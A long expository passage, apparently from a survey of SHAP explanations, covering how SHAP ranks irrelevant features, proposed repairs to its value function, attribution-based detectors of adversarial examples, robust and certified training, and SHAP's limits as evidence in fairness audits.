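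When features and outputs vary continuously, the definition of sufficiency needs a tolerance δ, and two outputs count as the same if they differ by no more than δ. With a small δ, Létoffé and colleagues get SHAP values of 0 for the relevant feature and 0.5 for the other in a model with sudden jumps. They also construct a Lipschitz-continuous model, whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate and so has no jumps. They report the same values for this model, but the formula and parameter they print give 0 for the relevant feature and 0.25 for the other. For differentiable models, which have no sharp corners either, they cite their own earlier work instead of giving an example.

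These models prove that SHAP can misrank features even when a model is continuous. Their designers chose the numbers to make the contributions cancel, so the examples don't show how often this happens in trained models.

Relevance is also less informative for quantities than for decisions. If the lender wanted to guarantee that the applicant's score stayed within a point of 15, it would have to fix all three features. All three would then be equally relevant, so relevance could not be used to rank them.

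### Does irrelevant mean unimportant?

Defenders of SHAP usually reply to critics that it measures average influence and was never a test of logical sufficiency. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020), which predates the dispute, describes SHAP as an average over orderings of the features, with no causal meaning. It compares SHAP with a score for causal responsibility and finds that the two are somewhat correlated but rest on different principles. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects the defenders' reply, arguing that a feature of the greatest importance can get a score of zero and that this contradicts what Štrumbelj and Kononenko said about influence.

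But Štrumbelj and Kononenko were paraphrasing the dummy axiom, and x₂ isn't a dummy in the OR example, because learning that it is 0 lowers the expected output from 3/4 to 1/2. The axiom also doesn't imply that a feature with a SHAP value of zero has no influence, and the honours student's status shows that such a feature can have some. The critics have therefore refuted a careless reading of SHAP values, not the axiom. People do read them carelessly, as the researchers in the last section did when they assumed that criteria with SHAP values near zero had no effect.

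SHAP can rank an irrelevant feature above the features that settle a decision. One of the four-feature functions in Huang and Marques-Silva's search returns 0 for only three of its 16 inputs. All three have x₁ = 0, and each differs from the input (0, 0, 0, 1) in exactly one of the other features. At that input the function returns 1, and x₁ is irrelevant because, with the other three features fixed, the output is 1 whatever x₁ is. Yet x₁ has a SHAP value of −0.172, larger in magnitude than the 0.120 that each of the others gets.

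Huang and Marques-Silva present this as a failure of SHAP. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) calls irrelevant features "absolutely unimportant". That is hard to accept for x₁, whose value makes the prediction so fragile. With x₁ = 0, changing any one of the other features turns the output to 0, whereas with x₁ = 1 the output would have been 1 whatever their values.

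The better ranking therefore depends on what the reader wants to know. SHAP ranks the applicant's features by how much each lowered the score relative to the average, which isn't the same as identifying the facts that settled the refusal. A lender that has to state its principal reasons should know which of the two it is reporting. Sheh, in *SHAP and the Reason for Explanation*, argues more generally that explanation methods differ in what they can do and that a mismatch with the application's requirements "is a bad idea". Huang and Marques-Silva expect SHAP to mislead decision makers, but their experiments compared scores and didn't test anyone's decisions.

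### Changing the value function

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, trace the problem to the value function and keep the Shapley formula. They first replace the expected output with a different value: among inputs with the known feature values, the share that get the same prediction. For the honours student, this gives honours status a score of 0.5 and the other two features zero in both trees. But when a yes-or-no model returns 1, this share equals the expected output, so x₂ in the OR example keeps its score of −0.125.

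This change is easy to add to the existing software and hardly affects its running time. Létoffé and colleagues tested it on six small trees they had already used to illustrate SHAP's problems. With ordinary SHAP, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, and with the new version this never happened. It can still happen for other functions, such as the four-feature function above, because the new value function leaves that game unchanged.

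Létoffé and colleagues use a stricter value function, which gives a coalition a value of 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it isn't. A feature gets credit only in orders where adding it makes the coalition sufficient. Political scientists use the same calculation, the Shapley–Shubik index, to measure each voter's power. Létoffé and colleagues prove that with this value function, a feature's score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. In the OR example, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0.

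For the rejected applicant, income gets 2/3, and debt and missed payments get 1/6 each. The temperature and the two mutations got the same shares in the beetle example because there, too, the outcome required one feature and at least one of the other two. The shares don't reflect the direction or size of a feature's effect, so debt and missed payments come out equal even though one lowered the score by 5 points and the other by 15.

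These scores also depend on which values count as possible. If nobody could earn more than 80, any two of the applicant's features would guarantee a refusal, and each feature would get a score of 1/3. The lender has to choose the range of possible values, much as a SHAP user has to choose background data.

Huang and Marques-Silva had earlier suggested dropping the Shapley value. They proposed listing every minimal sufficient set and ranking features by how often they appear in those sets, with more weight for smaller sets. The number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of features.

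### What the repairs cost

If a score is zero exactly for the irrelevant features, computing it also identifies the relevant ones, so it must be at least as hard as deciding relevance. Fast algorithms can compute ordinary SHAP values for deterministic decomposable circuits, a family of logical models that includes binary decision trees, when the features are independent. But deciding relevance is hard (NP-complete) for this family as a whole, though not for single decision trees.

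Finding just one smallest sufficient set is often easier. In his 2026 talk, Marques-Silva lists fast methods for decision trees and for monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature's value never lowers the predicted class. The problem is hard in theory but manageable in practice for random forests and boosted trees, and the methods have only limited success with neural networks.

*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) proposes a way to estimate the repaired scores, which became a program called nuSHAP. The program samples random orders of the features. For complex models, it also checks sufficiency against a sample of inputs instead of all possible ones. A set of features counts as sufficient if every sampled row that matches the explained input on those features gets the same prediction. In tests that Létoffé and colleagues reported in 2026, nuSHAP took 49 seconds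 per image of a handwritten digit, compared with 281 for SHAP. On the smallest tables, SHAP was faster, taking 0.1 seconds or less compared with 1.5 for nuSHAP.

The same tests measured how much the two programs' top five features overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap ranged from 0 for the digits to 0.84 for a data set of iris flowers. Létoffé and colleagues summarise this as "essentially no correlation", which doesn't fit the iris result. The two programs estimate different quantities, so low overlap isn't evidence of error in either one.

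Checking against a sample can also make a set of features look sufficient when it isn't. Suppose no other past applicant has exactly the rejected applicant's income or debt, but some people with two missed payments got loans. Income alone and debt alone then both pass the check, because no row contradicts them. Each gets a score of 1/2, and missed payments get zero. Matching on ranges of income and debt, which Marques-Silva says the method allows, would bring more rows into the check, but someone would have to choose the ranges.

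## Whether SHAP can reveal and detect adversarial examples

If an attacker slightly alters an input to fool a model, someone who has both versions can compare their SHAP values to see which features moved the prediction. The operator of a working system usually has only the altered version and must use it to decide whether to raise an alarm. Even an explanation that correctly identifies what changed may give the operator no reason to suspect an attack.

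### A correct explanation without a culprit

Suppose a linear model has 1,000 features, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker moves every feature by 0.1 in the direction that raises the output. The output rises by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.0. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, so each SHAP value rises by only 0.001. These equal increases add up to the whole change, so no feature is more responsible for it than any other.

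Detection can be impossible in such a case. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the average output is 0, and the model accepts any input with a positive output. The SHAP values of unaltered inputs are then typically about 0.01 away from zero, ten times the size of the shift. The attack raises an input's score from −0.5 to +0.5, so the model accepts it. About 6% of ordinary inputs score at least that high, so the score isn't suspicious either.

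The attack adds a multiple of the weights to the input, and with these data, everything else about an input is independent of its score. Altered inputs that started at −0.5 therefore have the same distribution as ordinary inputs that score +0.5. No detector that examines one input at a time can tell them apart, with or without SHAP. Detection is possible only if the attack leaves some other trace, such as a change in the usual relationship between features.

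### Attacks on a few features

If the attacker can change only ten of the 1,000 features, each has to move by ten standard deviations to raise the output by 1.0. Each of their SHAP values then rises by 0.1, ten times the usual size, and the ten bars stand out on the chart. Shifts that large would also be obvious in the features themselves. In a text, though, the altered words can be ordinary, so SHAP values are more useful for spotting the change.

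In *EnsembleSHAP*, Wang and Jia (2026) study classifiers that label many random subsets of a text's words and take a majority vote. An attacker who alters some of the words can change the vote only through subsets that contain at least one altered word, because the other subsets get the same label as before. EnsembleSHAP scores each word by how often the subsets containing it get the winning label, so the altered words tend to rank higher. Wang and Jia prove that if an attacker changes the prediction by altering a small number of words, at least one of them will be among the top-ranked words.

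EnsembleSHAP's scores add up to the winning label's share of the vote and rank the words in the same order as Shapley values would, but they aren't Shapley values and don't satisfy the dummy or additivity axioms. The guarantee applies only to classifiers that vote in this way. According to Wang and Jia, existing methods based on Shapley values or LIME offer no comparable guarantee.

A chart can also point to the wrong features when the features are linked. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) examines malware classifiers that analyze Windows programs without running them. The features describe parts of one file, and these parts depend on each other through the file's structure, the compiler and any compression. Conditional SHAP then gives some credit to features the classifier doesn't use, and interventional SHAP runs the classifier on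 feature combinations that no real program would have. Either version could therefore mislead an analyst who wants to know what an attacker changed. The paper recommends SHAP only as a limited diagnostic, with a stated data distribution and checks by a malware expert.

### The case for detection

The argument for detecting attacks from SHAP values has four premises.

1. Attacks change how features contribute to the prediction.
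2. SHAP values register that change.
3. Ordinary unusual inputs don't look the same.
4. The difference remains when the attacker knows about the detector.

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, give a reason to believe that adversarial attacks change SHAP contributions. Some features that help a network recognise a car, such as wheels and windows, are hard to alter without visibly changing the picture. Others are faint patterns that predict the class well but are easy to change. An attack should mostly affect the faint patterns, so an unusual mixture of features should support the network's new answer. In one example, an image of a car that the network classified as a cat had a SHAP pattern partly typical of cars and partly typical of cats.

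The total of the SHAP values moves with the model's output, so an attack that changes the output must also change the total. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) tested this on a network that identifies how a radio signal encodes data. As the attack grew stronger, the Shapley values of the signal's 128 data points fell and more of them turned negative. If these values explain the score of the true class, as the use of labelled signals suggests, their total had to fall when the attack lowered that score. A detector doesn't know the true class, and the paper acknowledges that missing labels make it impractical to apply SHAP directly to received signals.

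A useful detector therefore needs a pattern that it can recognise without knowing the right answer.

### Detectors trained on attributions

Fidel and colleagues looked for such a pattern near the end of the network. They calculated SHAP values for the neurons in the last layer before the output, with one value per neuron for each of the ten classes. They then trained a second neural network to distinguish the SHAP values of normal images from those of altered ones, and tested it on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The attacks included the one-step method behind the panda example (FGSM), versions that repeat smaller steps (BIM and PGD), and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change that fools the model.

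They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the detector scores a random altered image as more suspicious than a random normal one. Random guessing gives 0.5. For attacks included in training, the AUC was 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. For attacks left out of training, it was 0.965 and 0.973. They also report high detection rates for most attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

The unseen attacks resembled some that the detector had trained on. Fidel and colleagues left out one combination of attack method and distance measure at a time, so the detector could still train on the same method with a different measure. BIM and PGD are also similar attack methods.

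It is also unclear how much SHAP contributed. The last layer of such a network computes class scores as a linear function of neurons' activity, then converts them to probabilities. If the SHAP values explain those scores, each value is a fixed weight times the difference between a neuron's activity and its average. A detector could then learn the same thing from the activity itself. Fidel and colleagues list earlier detectors that use neurons' activity, but don't test one on the same attacks.

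In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) used a simpler attribution method than SHAP. They set one input value at a time to zero and recorded how much the probability of the predicted class fell. The attributions were more spread out on altered images, so a detector could flag an image when the spread exceeded a threshold.

Part of the difference may come from how confident the network is. Suppose hiding a pixel lowers the log odds of the predicted class by 0.1. If the network is 99% confident, the probability falls by about 0.001, but if it is 50% confident, the probability falls by about 0.025. The attribution is about 25 times as large in the second case, although the pixel has the same effect on the log odds. A wide spread may therefore only mean that the network has low confidence in its prediction. Yang and colleagues found that this version worked poorly when the attacker made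 the network highly confident in its wrong answer.

The full method, ML-LOO, also measures the spread of attributions for neurons in the middle layers. It combines these measurements using a model trained on both normal and altered images. The table shows how many attacks it caught at false-alarm rates of 1% and 5% when its training included the same kind of attack. ResNet and DenseNet are image networks, and CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

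| Images and network | Carlini–Wagner, 1% | Carlini–Wagner, 5% | PGD, 1% | PGD, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 86% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 33% | 84% | 99% | 99% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 33% | 70% | 94% | 99% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 7% | 66% | 21% | 75% |

In the last row, the AUC for the Carlini–Wagner attack is 0.958, close to the figures Fidel and colleagues report. A detector with a high AUC can thus still miss 93% of attacks when its false alarms are limited to 1% of normal images.

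Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, later tested the spread of attributions without training on altered images. They looked only at the network's output layer and computed attributions with Integrated Gradients instead of by hiding pixels. Their own detector, PASA, adds noise to an image and measures how much the network's output and the attributions change. It also learns its thresholds from normal images alone. The table gives the average AUC over all the attacks they tried.

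| Images and network | Spread of attributions | PASA |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.47 | 0.79 |

For the BIM attack on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the AUC for the spread was below 0.2, so the altered images usually had a narrower spread than the normal ones. Yang and colleagues had seen the opposite. These results show that a wide spread isn't a general sign of an attack, but they don't refute the full ML-LOO method, which uses more layers and trains on attacks. PASA's results were also uneven. At a 1% false-alarm setting, it caught 82% of Carlini–Wagner attacks on the CIFAR-10 ResNet but only 7% on the VGG network.

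Detectors can also work without using the attacked model. *FeatureLens* (2025) calculates 51 statistics from the image, describing properties such as its frequencies, edges and textures, and passes them to a simple classifier. The paper reports high accuracy on new kinds of attack as well as familiar ones. If an attack changes these properties, a detector built on SHAP values needs to do better than one that measures them directly.

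### A test on network traffic

Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, applied the idea to a neural network that detects malicious traffic among internet-connected devices. The data came from a test site with 105 devices. They calculated SHAP values for each traffic record with the shap package's version of Deep SHAP, then trained an autoencoder on the values from unaltered records. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. If it reconstructs a record's SHAP values badly, the system raises an alarm.

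The detector's training data contained no attacks. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 10,000 unaltered records and 10,000 altered records for each attack. They compared it with a detector based on adversarial training, a standard defence that trains a model on altered examples. DeepFool is an attack that looks for the smallest change that moves an input across the model's decision boundary.

| | SHAP-based detector | Comparison detector |
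|---|---|---|
| FGSM attacks caught | 99.5% | 89.8% |
| PGD attacks caught | 100% | 92.1% |
| DeepFool attacks caught | 99.0% | 66.5% |
| False alarms | 0.45% | 2.65% |

The attacks also changed how features ranked by average SHAP value. Under FGSM, the time between packets rose from 33rd to second. This supports the premise that attacks change SHAP values, but the published rankings probably contain a mistake. The average SHAP values for FGSM and DeepFool are identical for all 39 features, even though the attacks work differently and the detector missed 52 records from one and 96 from the other.

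The 0.45% false-alarm rate probably does not measure how often harmless traffic sets off an alarm. According to Sharma and colleagues' formula, the detector's SHAP values come only from malicious traffic, so "clean" appears to mean malicious traffic that nobody had altered to evade the classifier. The comparison with the other detector is also hard to interpret, because the paper says in one place that the other detector trained on FGSM examples and in another that both detectors trained only on clean data.

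Even a false-alarm rate of 0.45% can be too high when attacks are rare. If one record in 10,000 is altered, a million records contain 100 attacks. The detector would catch about 99 of them and raise about 4,500 false alarms, so 98% of its alarms would be false.

### Ordinary inputs that look suspicious

False-alarm rates depend on which normal inputs the researchers test. Yang and colleagues used only normal images that the network had classified correctly, as did Bhusal and colleagues. That leaves out blurred, odd or ambiguous pictures that the network gets wrong without any attack. If a detector is really responding to uncertainty, those pictures are the most likely to cause false alarms.

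Ordinary changes in the data can also alter SHAP values. *Explanation Shift* (2023) points out that this can happen even when the distribution of predictions stays the same. Suppose a model adds two features. In the training data, the first ranges from 0 to 1 and the second from 1 to 2. Later the two swap ranges. The predictions are distributed as before, but the first feature's SHAP value now averages +1 instead of 0, and the second's averages −1. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses changes in the distribution of SHAP values as a warning that new data differ from the training data. A company that used this signal to detect attacks would have to find out whether an alarm was caused by an attacker or, say, a new group of customers.

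Even small changes that fail to fool a model can move its SHAP values. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, altered records of phishing websites and network traffic. One of their attacks, ZOO, tests small changes in each feature to find which direction harms the model. This hardly works on XGBoost's trees, because a record usually stays on the same leaves after a small change, so ZOO's alterations are close to random noise. On the phishing data, XGBoost's accuracy was 98.1% without an attack and averaged 98.0% under ZOO, but its SHAP values moved.

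Rajhans and Khawarev call the movement in SHAP values substantial, but their stability index can't establish its size. The index divides the average movement at each attack strength by the movement at the greatest strength, so it measures how early the SHAP values move as the attack gets stronger, not how far. On encrypted network traffic, XGBoost's index was 0.056. For their ten evenly spaced strengths, starting at zero, the formula gives almost exactly this value if the weakest nonzero attack moves the SHAP values as far as the strongest. That attack changed each feature by at most a thirtieth of a standard deviation. A detector that reacted to such movements could also react to harmless measurement noise.

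These experiments show why a detector's false-alarm test should include noisy records and data from new sources, as well as familiar inputs that the model gets right. They don't show that attacks and ordinary inputs always look alike. Rajhans and Khawarev didn't build a detector, and the index doesn't compare ZOO's effect on SHAP values with that of a successful attack.

### When the attacker knows about the detector

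*Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2019) argues that attributions can help detect adversarial examples because an attacker would have to both fool the model and make the attributions look natural. It found that FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack did not do both. This is weak evidence, because these attacks are designed only to fool the model. Wang and Jia cite work from 2023 on attacks that cause a wrong prediction while preserving the original explanation.

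Fidel and colleagues left attacks by someone who knows about their detector to future work. They noted that such an attack isn't trivial, because the calculation of SHAP values isn't differentiable. Sharma and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows everything about the traffic classifier, but they tested only attacks aimed at that classifier. So neither study tested whether a detector based on SHAP values would withstand an informed attacker. Bhusal and colleagues did test their detector, PASA, against such an attacker and describe its performance as still competitive, but PASA uses Integrated Gradients instead of SHAP values and also checks the network's output.

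The choice of attack makes a large difference even before anyone adapts it to a detector. Rajhans and Khawarev's XGBoost model for phishing had an average accuracy of 36% under Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that harm the model. The same model would seem almost invulnerable if tested only with ZOO.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt claims of reliable detection. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that anyone with a detector that withstands all changes up to a distance ε could build a classifier that withstands all changes up to ε/2. A detector withstands a change if it either rejects the altered input or classifies it correctly.

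1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts the input, use its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search within a distance of ε/2 for another input that it accepts, and use that label.

Suppose an attacker has moved an input by at most ε/2. The search can always succeed, because the original input is within range and the detector accepts it. Any other input in range is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector either rejects it or labels it correctly. Any input the search finds is therefore labeled correctly.

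The search would usually take far too long, but the result is still useful for checking claims about detectors. If a detector handles 90% of CIFAR-10 images under changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, there must be a classifier that is right on 90% of them under changes of up to 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifiers trained without extra data reached about 79%. The claims made for 12 of the 14 published detectors he examined implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. Later tests broke many of the published defences completely.

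The detection rates that Fidel and Sharma and their colleagues report are for particular attacks, so they are consistent with the theorem. But the theorem implies that extending those rates to every small change would be a breakthrough in robust classification, which is a lot to expect from adding SHAP values to a model that is itself easy to fool.

### What detection costs

An ordinary prediction takes one run of the model. The cost of a detector depends on how it calculates its attributions.

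| Method | Model runs for one input |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction | 1 |
| Hiding each value of a CIFAR-10 image in turn, as in ML-LOO | 3,073 |
| KernelSHAP with 200 coalitions and 100 background examples | 20,000 |
| Shapley values for a voting classifier, with 1,000 altered texts and 1,000 votes each | 1,000,000 |

The KernelSHAP settings come from Rajhans and Khawarev, who used them for a small neural network. Wang and Jia give the figures for the voting classifier and say that both numbers can exceed 1,000 in practice. EnsembleSHAP avoids the extra runs by reusing the votes the classifier has already collected, which adds only about 0.03 seconds.

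Deep SHAP needs much less computation than KernelSHAP, but with 100 background examples it still takes about 100 passes through the network. Fidel and colleagues' method can need less, because it explains only the last layer and the network has already calculated everything before that. Sharma and colleagues describe their detector as fast enough for devices with limited computing power, but they report no timings.

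Running a large language model thousands of extra times per prompt would rarely be practical. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a detector for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give answers that its developer trained it to refuse. The detector needs only one run of the language model. It feeds the probabilities that the model assigns to the first five tokens into a simple classifier and doesn't use SHAP. It caught more than 93% of attacks with a false-alarm rate below 12%.

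That false-alarm rate would be too high for blocking prompts automatically, since a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day could wrongly block up to 120,000 of them. A detector that needs little compute could instead flag suspicious inputs, and an analyst could run SHAP on those alone.

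## Whether explanations can make a model robust or vouch for it

Computing SHAP values doesn't change a model, so an attack will work just as well afterwards as it did before. Any gain in robustness has to come from what someone does with the values, such as removing a feature or retraining the model with a penalty on unwanted attributions.

### Removing a feature

Removal works best when a model depends heavily on one thing it should ignore, as with the classifier that recognised posts about atheism partly by the word "Posting". If its owner deletes the message headers and retrains it without that word, nobody can sway it by adding "Posting" to a text. The new classifier may pick up some other irrelevant word, so the owner has to check again.

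Removing features does little against an attack that spreads over many of them. In the linear model with 1,000 features from the last section, an attacker who moves every feature by 0.1 raises the output by 1.0. If the owner deletes the ten features with the largest SHAP values, the same attack still raises the output by 0.99. Correcting a faulty feature, as the hospital could with its blank anaesthesia fields, makes predictions more accurate but doesn't defend against an attacker either.

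### Penalising attributions during training

An owner who wants to keep the features can try to change how the model uses them. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, add a penalty called an attribution prior to the quantity that training minimises:

L(θ; X, y) + λ × Ω(Φ(θ, X)).

L is the usual measure of error for a model with parameters θ. Φ contains the model's attributions for the training examples, Ω measures how far they are from what the owner wants, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

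Training needs new attributions at every step, and SHAP's sampling methods would be far too slow for this. Erion and colleagues instead use expected gradients, which average Integrated Gradients over the background data. For an input x and a background example x′, feature i gets (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the model's average slope in that feature along the straight line from x′ to x. Like SHAP values, the averaged attributions add up to the prediction minus the average output, and in a linear model the two methods give identical numbers. One background example per training example is enough at each step, because the errors average out over training.

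Of the three penalties tested, one encouraged a network that predicts leukaemia patients' responses to drugs to give similar attributions to related genes. This improved its predictions, but not when a random gene network replaced the real one, so the improvement came from the biological knowledge. Another penalty favoured models that rely on few features, which improved predictions of death within ten years when only 100 patients were available for training.

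The third penalty, which encouraged neighbouring pixels to have similar attributions, was the one tested for robustness. On CIFAR-10 images with heavy random noise, the penalised network was more than twice as accurate as an ordinary one, but the penalty lowered accuracy on clean images from 93% to 85%. A weaker penalty kept accuracy on clean images at 92.5% but improved accuracy on noisy images only slightly.

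Erion and colleagues did not test against deliberate attacks. These are much harder to withstand than random noise, because the effects of noise mostly cancel out.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, did test deliberate attacks, but they used Grad-CAM instead of SHAP. Grad-CAM highlights the regions of an image that most affect a network's output. The table shows how accurately networks classified four sets of photographs under a PGD attack. DRE trains a network to have consistent explanations across different data, and SGDrop hides the regions it relies on most. EGAT, the paper's own method, combines penalties on explanations with adversarial training.

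| Training method | Caltech101 | LabelMe | SUN09 | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.5% | 4.2% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| DRE | 77.4% | 7.3% | 5.9% | 13.1% |
| SGDrop | 70.4% | 6.6% | 6.1% | 13.1% |
| EGAT | 98.2% | 55.7% | 52.2% | 45.2% |

Guiding the explanations without adversarial training helped on Caltech101 but hardly at all on the other three datasets. EGAT did far better, but the comparison doesn't include standard adversarial training alone, so we can't tell how much guiding the explanations contributed. Chen and colleagues report that removing any part of EGAT's penalty reduced either robustness or the quality of explanations. As a rough substitute for human guidance, they used a greyscale copy of each photograph, which marks a bright background as important even if the object is dark.

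### Adversarial training and certificates

Adversarial training doesn't need explanations. It looks for parameters that minimise the average of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y).

Adversarial training uses an attack such as PGD to search for the change to each training example, within a size limit, that most increases the model's error. It then trains the model to reduce its error on the altered example. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that the search may miss the worst change, so adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness to untried attacks. Researchers have often overestimated how well defences work. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a re-evaluation of more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, in which most were over 10 percentage points less robust than reported.

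*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard with ordinary models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, and 75.3% when AutoAttack could change each colour value by up to 8/255. The best ordinary model reached 99.5% on unaltered images. On ImageNet, the 30 robust models averaged 73.1% on unaltered images, 8.5 points below ordinary models with the same architecture, and 46.7% when an attack could change each colour value by up to 4/255. The newest models compared date from 2024.

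Certified robustness gives a proof instead of a test result. For a particular input, a certificate guarantees that no change up to a stated size can alter the prediction. One way to get it uses the Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the network's class scores can change. If the highest score leads the next by m, the prediction can't change within a Euclidean distance of

m / (√2 × L).

With L = 1 and a lead of 0.7, that distance is about 0.5. The calculation takes only one run of the network, but it requires first building a network with a small, known L that still classifies well.

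Randomised smoothing instead adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote of the model's predictions. Formal verification uses a solver to check that no permitted change alters the prediction. The table compares these methods with SHAP.

| Method | Makes the model more robust? | Guarantees a stable prediction? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing SHAP values | No | No | Usually many model runs per explanation |
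| Adversarial training | Yes | No | Attacks during training |
| Formal verification | No | Yes, if the proof succeeds | A search that can be infeasible for large networks |
| Randomised smoothing | Yes | With high probability | Many model runs per prediction |
| Lipschitz-bounded network | Yes | Yes, within the calculated distance | Restrictions on the network's design |

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names randomised smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the best current methods for input changes measured by Euclidean distance. Most Lipschitz networks had 32 million parameters or fewer until Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained versions with one to two billion. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network both classifies correctly and certifies. On ImageNet, *LipNeXt* raised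 it by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks at a distance of 1.

That distance is smaller than the changes allowed in Bunzel's ImageNet tests. If colour values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224 × 224 picture by 4/255 moves the picture a distance of about 6. A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the prediction is right. If the network mistakes a panda for a gibbon, the certificate only proves that it will make the same mistake for every picture within the certified distance.

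### Stable explanations

Robust training can improve explanations. *Robust Explainability* (2021) describes how adversarially trained networks have attribution maps that better match human vision, which researchers called an "unexpected benefit". *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) found that adversarial training was particularly effective on CIFAR-10 at keeping attributions steady when the input changes slightly.

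An explanation is stable if similar inputs get similar attributions. Chen and colleagues express this as

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ ≤ κ × ‖x − x′‖,

where a smaller κ means a more stable explanation.

For interventional SHAP, a limit follows from the model's own Lipschitz constant. If the output can't change faster than L, neither can a coalition's worth, which is an average of outputs over the same background data. A marginal contribution is the difference between two such worths, so it can change at most twice as fast. The same limit applies to the average of the marginal contributions:

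|φⱼ(x) − φⱼ(x′)| ≤ 2L × ‖x − x′‖.

With L = 1, if two inputs are 0.1 apart, each feature's SHAP values for them differ by at most 0.2. The argument doesn't work for conditional SHAP, because changing the known values also changes which absent values are likely.

A decision tree has no such limit because its output jumps. In the lender's small tree, an applicant with a missed payment and an income of 49 scores 20, and income has an interventional SHAP value of −16. With an income of 51, the applicant would score 60, and income would have a value of +18. The explanation is unstable because the model is, and smoothing the explanation would hide the jump from the applicant.

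Stable SHAP values limit how far a prediction can move, since they add up to it. If none of 1,000 values changes by more than 0.001, the output can't change by more than 1.0. But the attack on the linear model changed its output by exactly that much. To use this limit as a guarantee, the owner would also need to know how much the SHAP values change at every nearby input, which one explanation can't show.

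Chen and colleagues prove a different bound, for a picture whose background changes by Δ while the object stays the same. The output changes by at most

s × ‖Δ‖ + (κ/2) × ‖Δ‖²,

where s is the size of the model's slope with respect to the background in the original picture. The first term is the largest change possible if the slope stayed constant, and the second allows for the slope changing along the way. The proof treats the explanation as the model's slope, which Grad-CAM is not. It also requires the slope to change gradually, whereas in the kind of network they trained it can jump. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee the results in their table.

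Stability also says nothing about accuracy. A program that printed the same chart for every applicant would have a κ of zero.

### SHAP as evidence in an audit

SHAP explanations have failed to show that models were deciding by race or sex, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) note in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. They conclude that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model's decision process is fair. By their reasoning, a lender could not prove to a regulator that its model treats men and women fairly by submitting SHAP charts in which sex has a value of zero.

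SHAP can still provide evidence against a model. The dummy axiom gives zero to any feature the model ignores, so if the exact interventional value for sex isn't zero, the model's output must depend on sex for at least some inputs. A value of zero doesn't show that the model ignores sex, because a feature's effects can cancel out, as they did for the honours student. A model that isn't given applicants' sex can also reject women more often, for example if it relies on income and the women who apply earn less.

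An auditor can check for this by comparing decisions on real cases. Among several tests, Popoola and Sheppard define statistical parity, which requires the same approval rate in each group. Equalised odds requires the approval rate to be the same across groups among people who would repay, and also among people who wouldn't. In this invented example, the lender passes one test and fails the other.

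| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 80 | 60 |
| Approved and would repay | 56 | 42 |
| Approved and would not repay | 4 | 8 |
| Total approved | 60 | 50 |

Among both men and women, the lender approves 70% of applicants who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't, so equalised odds holds. But overall it approves 60% of men and only 50% of women, so statistical parity fails. No explanation method can show which test matters. The auditor also needs to estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid, since the lender only observes repayment on loans it grants.

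An auditor who can run the model can change the recorded sex in real applications and count how many decisions change. This directly tests whether the model uses that field, while the comparison of approval rates also reflects the effects of income and other related features.

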